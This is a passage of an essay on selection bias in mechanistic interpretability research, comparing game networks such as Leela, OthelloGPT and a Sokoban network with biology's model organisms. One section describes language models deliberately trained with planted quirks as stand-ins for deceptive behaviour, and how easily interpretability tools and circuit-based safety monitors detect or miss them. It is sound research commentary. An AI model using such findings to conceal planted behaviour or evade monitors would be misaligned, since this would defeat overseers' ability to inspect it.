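Researchers also select which examples to study within a single network. Jenner's team kept only chess puzzles that Leela solves. This excluded the forgotten puzzles described in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, in which the network finds the solution partway through its computation but plays a different move.

The omitted puzzles are also of a distinctive kind. In a general set of puzzles, 57% of these forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solutions that the network plays. The network even has the means to notice its mistake. It has a second output that estimates who will win, and when the researchers applied it to the positions after each move, it preferred the correct one in 97% of the forgotten puzzles. (This takes a separate run of the network for each position, so it doesn't show that the network had this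 comparison available when it chose its move.)

A similar problem affects research on language models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on the mechanisms inside neural networks. Several people who studied game networks contributed to it, including Garriga-Alonso, Nanda and McGrath. The review cites evidence that a circuit can match a model's average performance on a task and still approximate the model poorly on individual examples. Barez and colleagues warn that a safety monitor based on such a circuit could misread what the model is doing on inputs the researchers never tried.

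Keeping only solved examples therefore weakens any claim that a mechanism determines what a network will do. It barely weakens the original claim about Leela, because Jenner and colleagues said only that the network looks ahead in certain states.

### Finding only what researchers look for

As Sharkey and colleagues point out, probes can find only concepts that researchers already have and can define precisely. Networks may use others. For example, one small transformer learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Researchers understood only afterwards that it used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would.

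In research on games, this bias has led to false negatives as well as flattering results. Researchers at first missed both OthelloGPT's distinction between "mine" and "yours" and the Sokoban network's rejected routes because they had trained their probes to detect something else.

This bias most affects claims that a network *lacks* something. No study of Leela has found an evaluation of the position at the end of each line, but the network might store one in a form that nobody has thought of. The bias also affects claims to have explained a whole network, because the unlabeled parts, such as some of the Sokoban network's channels, may be doing something for which researchers have no concept.

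Positive findings are more reliable if researchers have tested them by intervention. Researchers had to come up with the concepts "mine" and "yours", but changing a disc's owner inside the network would not have produced the correct new set of legal moves if the network did not use the distinction. A successful edit still doesn't show that the researchers' description is the best one, because, as Barez and colleagues note, several descriptions can fit the same causal evidence.

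### Failures that stay in the drawer

Research on a circuit usually involves a long series of guesses and tests. Sharkey and colleagues say that papers usually leave out this process and present only the final description, and that researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions.

This is not direct evidence that failed projects go unpublished. Nobody has counted such projects in this field, so an absence of papers is hard to interpret. For example, the lack of recent studies like Du's on Go could mean that nobody has tried, or that several groups have tried and given up. Only the second would suggest that the methods may not work on large boards.

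Researchers in this field do publish some disappointing results. Lindsey and colleagues, for instance, acknowledged that their tracing method usually fails to give a satisfying explanation. Without that admission, a reader of their ten or so case studies might assume the method nearly always works.

The choice of task adds to the problem. Sharkey and colleagues use the term "streetlight interpretability" for studying tasks because they are simple to define and analyse, like looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. They report that attempts on arbitrary tasks have gone less well. Published success rates are therefore a poor guide to how a method will do on a new network or task. An individual result with a large, repeated causal effect is much more reliable, because it is hard to get hundreds of edited boards to behave correctly just by trying many analyses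 and reporting the best.

### What biologists learned from frogs and flies

Biologists have argued for decades about what they can learn from convenient species. In *What's so special about model organisms?*, Ankeny and Leonelli (2011) say researchers should specify both a species' representational target, the phenomenon it is used to study, and its representational scope, how many other species the results apply to. When early anatomists studied a frog's lungs, the target was respiration and the scope was mammals.

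The distinction between target and scope is useful for OthelloGPT. Its target is the ability to build a world model from sequences, and the experiments on that ability are strong. But people have sometimes extended its scope to all language models without further evidence. Ankeny and Leonelli write that claims about scope often rest on a kind of promissory note, because the project can't establish them.

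In biology, shared ancestry gives those claims some support, but less than one might expect. The fruit fly and the roundworm *C. elegans* are highly specialised animals, and their genes often differ greatly from the corresponding genes in mammals.

Biologists' reasons for choosing a species can bias their conclusions. In *Model systems in developmental biology*, Bolker (1995) argued that the practical criteria biologists use are correlated with particular features of a species' evolution. Laboratories need embryos that grow fast, and it helps if they grow in much the same way every time, but species like that are not typical. Bolker concluded that the sample was "not merely small, but biased in particular ways", and that this had affected biologists' views of which aspects of development are important. For example, if laboratory embryos develop the same way whatever their surroundings, biologists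 may come to think that surroundings hardly matter. A review of Ankeny and Leonelli's later book, *Model Organisms*, similarly argues that such species are of limited use for medicine because people vary a great deal and their environment affects them.

The choice of games seems to bias research into planning. Researchers who want to check which move is best have to choose a game with fixed rules and no hidden information. A planner in such a game never has to gather information, guess what someone wants or reconsider its goal. These parts of planning can then look unimportant because researchers studying these networks never encounter them.

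The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) discusses neural networks as stand-ins for animals and people. The networks share no evolutionary history with either, so it is unclear how far the results extend. The entry describes a proposal by the philosopher Hardalupas to call them Krogh organisms rather than model organisms, after the physiologist August Krogh, who advised choosing for each problem the animal most convenient to study. Squid, for example, became important in nerve research because they have a very large nerve fibre that is easy to measure. Such animals are good for studying one mechanism but usually don't support broad generalisations.

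The Sokoban network fits this description fairly well. But there is more reason to treat a game network as a stand-in for a language model than for a mouse. Game networks and language models learn by similar adjustments to their weights, and OthelloGPT and Leela are transformers, as most language models are. Nobody knows how much internal similarity this guarantees.

Sharkey and colleagues say that a good model organism for interpretability should be public, cheap, easy to use and representative of a broad range of systems. Other researchers should also be able to repeat its training, with open data and several random starting points. FAR.AI's Sokoban network does well on most of these criteria but falls short on representativeness, which is the hardest to test.

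Popular organisms can also draw money and people away from other organisms. Ankeny and Leonelli describe biologists who felt pressure to work on an official model organism, or to claim that theirs was one, to get grants. Ensmenger similarly complained that chess tournaments drew programmers toward playing strength and away from theory. But the evidence from biology is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an analysis of 817,239 publications, in which the share using model organisms fell from about 26–28% in the 1980s to 21–22% in the 2010s. In the journal *Genetics*, however, the share of articles on species other than model organisms has declined sharply since 1960. Without similar figures for AI, the claim that games have crowded out better subjects is only a guess.

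Mice raised in very clean conditions can be a poor guide to human disease, so some biologists now expose laboratory mice to microbes again, which partly addresses the problem. Chawla and colleagues took a similar approach when they trained networks on two sets of Othello rules at once, but the games were still small and had full information.

### Misbehaving language models that are too easy to read

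The other kind of model organism is a language model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave or to have an odd habit. They test interpretability methods on these models too, to see whether the methods can discover the trained behavior. With these models, researchers can directly test whether the way they make a model organism affects what they find inside it.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 such models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military. The usual method gives a finished model extra training on examples of the quirk. They compared this with adding the quirk during a stage of the model's normal training, which is closer to how a real model might acquire an unwanted behaviour. They adjusted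 the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

Despite this, the models differed greatly in how easy they were to interpret. One of the methods tested was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk 41% of the time on average across the trained models, but only 11% of the time when the quirk had been part of normal training. The team also made another 96 models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers. When that teacher model had been trained to have the quirk, the oracle succeeded 16% of the time.

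Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance probably doesn't explain the gaps, although the team checked this for only one quirk. Mixing in unrelated text, which some researchers had hoped would make the models more realistic, didn't reliably make the quirks harder to find. A fondness for submarines may not be a good stand-in for deception, and all of these models have only about a billion parameters.

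But realistic training doesn't always make a model harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that the usual training often damages a model's other abilities. Some models trained to answer only yes or no could no longer give reasons. They also re-examined 19 models from the *Lottery* study by applying each model's final stage to its earlier activations, as Du had done in Go. The quirk was easier to find in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. So artificial training can make a model misleadingly easy or hard to read, depending on the method.

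Game networks have one clear advantage here, because nobody planted the plans that researchers found in them. But the *Lottery* results are a reason not to treat one training recipe as typical. The Sokoban networks in which FAR.AI's team found similar route-building all had the same design. A stronger test would be to train a network of a different design to imitate the original's moves, then see whether it develops the same kind of channels. If it played just as well without them, the tidy routes would probably depend heavily on the original design and training.

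### What one example can prove

Many of these biases don't matter if the claim is that something is possible, because one example is enough to prove it, even if researchers looked only where they were likely to find one. The Sokoban network is a counterexample to the claim that model-free training can never produce a network that builds and follows plans. OthelloGPT is a counterexample to the claim that a network trained to predict sequences can learn only surface statistics. Jenner and colleagues also presented their result as evidence that networks *can* learn look-ahead, so it doesn't matter for that claim that Leela is unusual.

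In 2019, mesa-optimizers were hypothetical, and whether they were possible was an open question. Safety researchers often need to know whether a danger is possible before they know how common it is. Using the same examples to judge how common it is becomes a problem, because examples chosen for convenience can't show that most capable networks plan, or that their plans will be readable.

The other defence of games is that researchers should first test their methods where they know the answers. Sharkey and colleagues recommend such tests, and mention a tool that other researchers checked on a simple model known to run a particular algorithm. Games provide a weaker kind of known answer. A chess engine can show that the rook should move to h4, and the rules of Othello determine the colour of every disc, but neither shows what a trained network computes. To know the computation in advance, researchers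 need networks whose weights they have written by hand, and these may not resemble trained ones.

Even so, games are useful for exposing methods that don't work. If a method fails in a game despite the tidy layout and short list of moves, researchers have good reason to distrust it elsewhere. The Sokoban probe for the player's movements predicted fairly well but gave little control, which suggested that other probes might have the same problem, and it later appeared with rhymes in language models. A method that succeeds in a game may have benefited from the game's simplicity, so researchers still need to test it on language models.
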